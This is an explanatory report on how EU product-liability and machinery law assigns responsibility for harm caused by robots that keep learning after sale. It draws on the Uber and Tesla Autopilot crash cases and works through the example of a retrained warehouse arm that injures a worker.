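Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability of the product to keep learning after it is sold. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This narrows the responsibility gap over who pays for harm, but not over who is to blame.

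Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. That defence could excuse almost any defect in a robot that changes every month, so the directive rules it out when the defect is due to software, a connected service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within the "manufacturer's control".

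The term covers changes that the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to, as well as the manufacturer's ability to supply updates, either itself or through another firm. The manufacturer doesn't need to foresee a particular push or be able to stop it. Among the senses of control that philosophers distinguish, the closest is the ability to make the robot behave differently next time.

Suppose a maker learns in 2028 that its robots push boxes too far on polished floors. It could send out a lower speed cap but doesn't, and a box injures someone in 2029. The maker can't defend itself by showing that the software was safe enough by the standards of 2027. If it had sent the update and the warehouse hadn't installed it, the maker would have a good defence, because a recital treats installation by the owner as outside the maker's control.

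### When a user becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The directive leaves the meaning of "substantial" to product-safety law where that law sets a threshold. For most robots, the threshold is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. A physical or digital change is substantial only if it meets three conditions:

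1. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

An owner who teaches a robot through a function the maker provides for this purpose will usually not meet the first condition. An owner who loads an unauthorised network may meet the first two conditions but not the last. Retraining can therefore make a robot more dangerous without legally making the owner its manufacturer. The regulation also exempts people who modify their own machines for non-professional use, so a family that retrains a household robot doesn't take on a manufacturer's duties under it.

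### Rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and until then a 2006 directive governs new machines. The regulation has special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy.

Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The maker of the box-pushing arm might define the task as pushing boxes of up to 10 kg and the space as everything within the arm's reach. But a box keeps sliding after the arm lets go, so this limit alone wouldn't protect someone standing beyond the arm's reach. The maker's risk assessment must cover that danger, as well as hazards the maker can foresee from the way the robot's behaviour is meant to evolve.

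The maker sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. For example, a robot arm may learn to push faster, but only within any speed cap that protects people.

The regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software and configuration, and to keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years. A self-evolving machine must also record how its software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions and keep those data for one year. If a safety filter approves a dangerous push, this record should help explain why, but the rule doesn't require a record of why the policy proposed the push.

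The regulation also requires that the machine can be corrected at all times to keep it safe, but it doesn't specify a method. Retraining a network can take days, so a maker would probably also want a faster method, such as a speed cap that it can lower immediately.

Learned safety systems face stricter checks before sale than engineered ones. If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to ensure a safety function, an independent body must always take part in the assessment. A conventional logic unit for the same function doesn't need an independent body if its maker follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A learned policy that only chooses how to push boxes doesn't trigger this requirement, even though it determines most of what the robot does.

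The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its reference to hazards that arise as behaviour evolves suggests the term means a robot that changes after the sale. It is less clear whether the special rules cover the many commercial robots whose networks stay fixed after training.

### The amendment of July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, exempted machinery from most of those rules. The European Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

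Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machines will have no equivalent AI-specific rules in the meantime. Workers would have had to wait under the AI Act too, because the amendment also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products to August 2028. They therefore lose no protection from moving machinery to a different law if the Commission is on time and its requirements are as strict as the Act's. EUROGIP similarly says that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Manufacturers can meanwhile use standards developed for the AI Act, but Social Europe replies that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

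### Two fatal crashes in the United States

No court has yet applied the new European rules to a robot with learned behaviour, but American cases on automated driving show how prosecutors and juries have divided responsibility between a person and a machine's maker.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, alternating instead between labels such as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software predicted her path without using her previous movements. The car also failed partly because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

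Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no civil jury decided Uber's share of the fault.

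A jury did decide that question in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and one of the two pedestrians.

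In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% at fault. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) puts the damages at about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The parties still disagree about whether Autopilot was defective and whether Tesla should pay punitive damages. In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The attorneys general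 of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's share. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported that Tesla blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness.

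Vasquez's conviction doesn't establish that Uber's software was acceptable, because a criminal case against one person doesn't divide the fault among everyone involved. In *Benavides*, the jury did divide fault between Tesla and McGee, and Tesla has to pay only its own share of the compensation. Under the EU directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If the same crash led to a successful claim in the EU, Tesla could owe the full compensation and would have to recover McGee's share from him. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

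### A retrained robot injures a worker

Suppose a warehouse in the EU buys a robot arm in March 2027. The arm pushes 10 kg boxes at 1.0 m/s to a mark 0.17 m away, on a floor with a friction coefficient μ of 0.30. In June the owner moves the mark to 0.40 m and uses the maker's teaching function to guide the arm through harder pushes. The arm learns to release boxes at 1.53 m/s. In July a contractor polishes the floor, which lowers μ to 0.20. The next box would slide 0.60 m, but a worker is standing 0.50 m from the release point. The box hits her ankle at 0.63 m/s, and she falls and breaks her wrist.

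Neither change alone would have hurt her. A box released at the old speed would have stopped after 0.255 m on the polished floor, and one released at the new speed would have stopped after 0.40 m on the old floor.

The worker's best claim is probably against the maker. The maker planned for owners to teach the arm, so the lesson was not a substantial modification and the owner didn't become the manufacturer. The worker could argue that the arm was defective from the start, because it let an owner teach pushes that were dangerous on a smooth floor. The maker would reply that the arm was safe until the lesson. If the court decides that the defect was a missing limit, then it existed on the day of sale. Even if the court decides that the defect was the lesson, the maker's defence is weak, because it authorised owners to change the arm in this way.

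The maker could point to its instructions. Suppose the arm can't release a box faster than 2 m/s and the manual excludes floors where μ is below 0.15. No box can then slide further than 1.36 m, and the manual might tell owners to keep people at least that far away. This would help the maker but might not be enough, because the Machinery Regulation requires makers to remove dangers or guard against them before relying on warnings.

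Any claim against the robot's owner for carelessness depends on national law. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays injured workers regardless of fault and shields employers from most claims by those workers. The insurer can try to recover its costs from the robot's maker.

The result could change if the owner hired a software firm to replace the network and remove the speed cap without the maker's agreement. If the faster arm then needed a light barrier wired into its safety controls, the change would be a substantial modification. Whoever carried it out would have to assess the robot again and could be liable as its manufacturer, except for defects in parts the change didn't affect. Under a recital, a product modified through software counts as put into service when the modification takes place, which would weaken any argument by the owner that it had only gone on using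 the robot. Courts have yet to test this.

The worker would be worst off if the replacement network made the arm more dangerous but required no new guards. In that case, the owner might not count as a manufacturer, and the original maker could argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The worker might have to rely on accident insurance or prove that somebody was careless.

### What the worker would have to prove

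An expert could run the old and new networks on the same arm, on both rough and polished floors, and measure the slide in each of the four cases. This would show how much the change in the network and the polishing each contributed, without anyone having to interpret the network's weights. But the expert would need both versions of the network and a reliable value for the floor's friction on the day of the accident, which is hard to reconstruct if the warehouse has since roughened the floor.

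The records may not be enough to support an injured worker's claim. Social Europe describes a forklift whose automatic brake fails to react to a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Machinery Regulation should improve on this, but it requires decision records to be kept for only a year, while the worker has three years to bring a claim. It requires them only so that manufacturers can show the authorities that a machine complies, and it doesn't give the worker a right to see them.

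The European Union's liability directive makes it easier for a person injured by a robot to prove her claim. Once she has made the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the case is still too technically difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise.

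She may not be able to get the recordings of the June lesson under these rules. If she sues the maker and the recordings are on the warehouse's computer, the directive's disclosure rule doesn't cover them, and she has to use whatever national procedure allows. A network on a supplier's server could be even harder to examine. The duty to record changes to software installed on the machine may not apply to it, and nobody can repeat the push unless the supplier has kept the version that was running that day.
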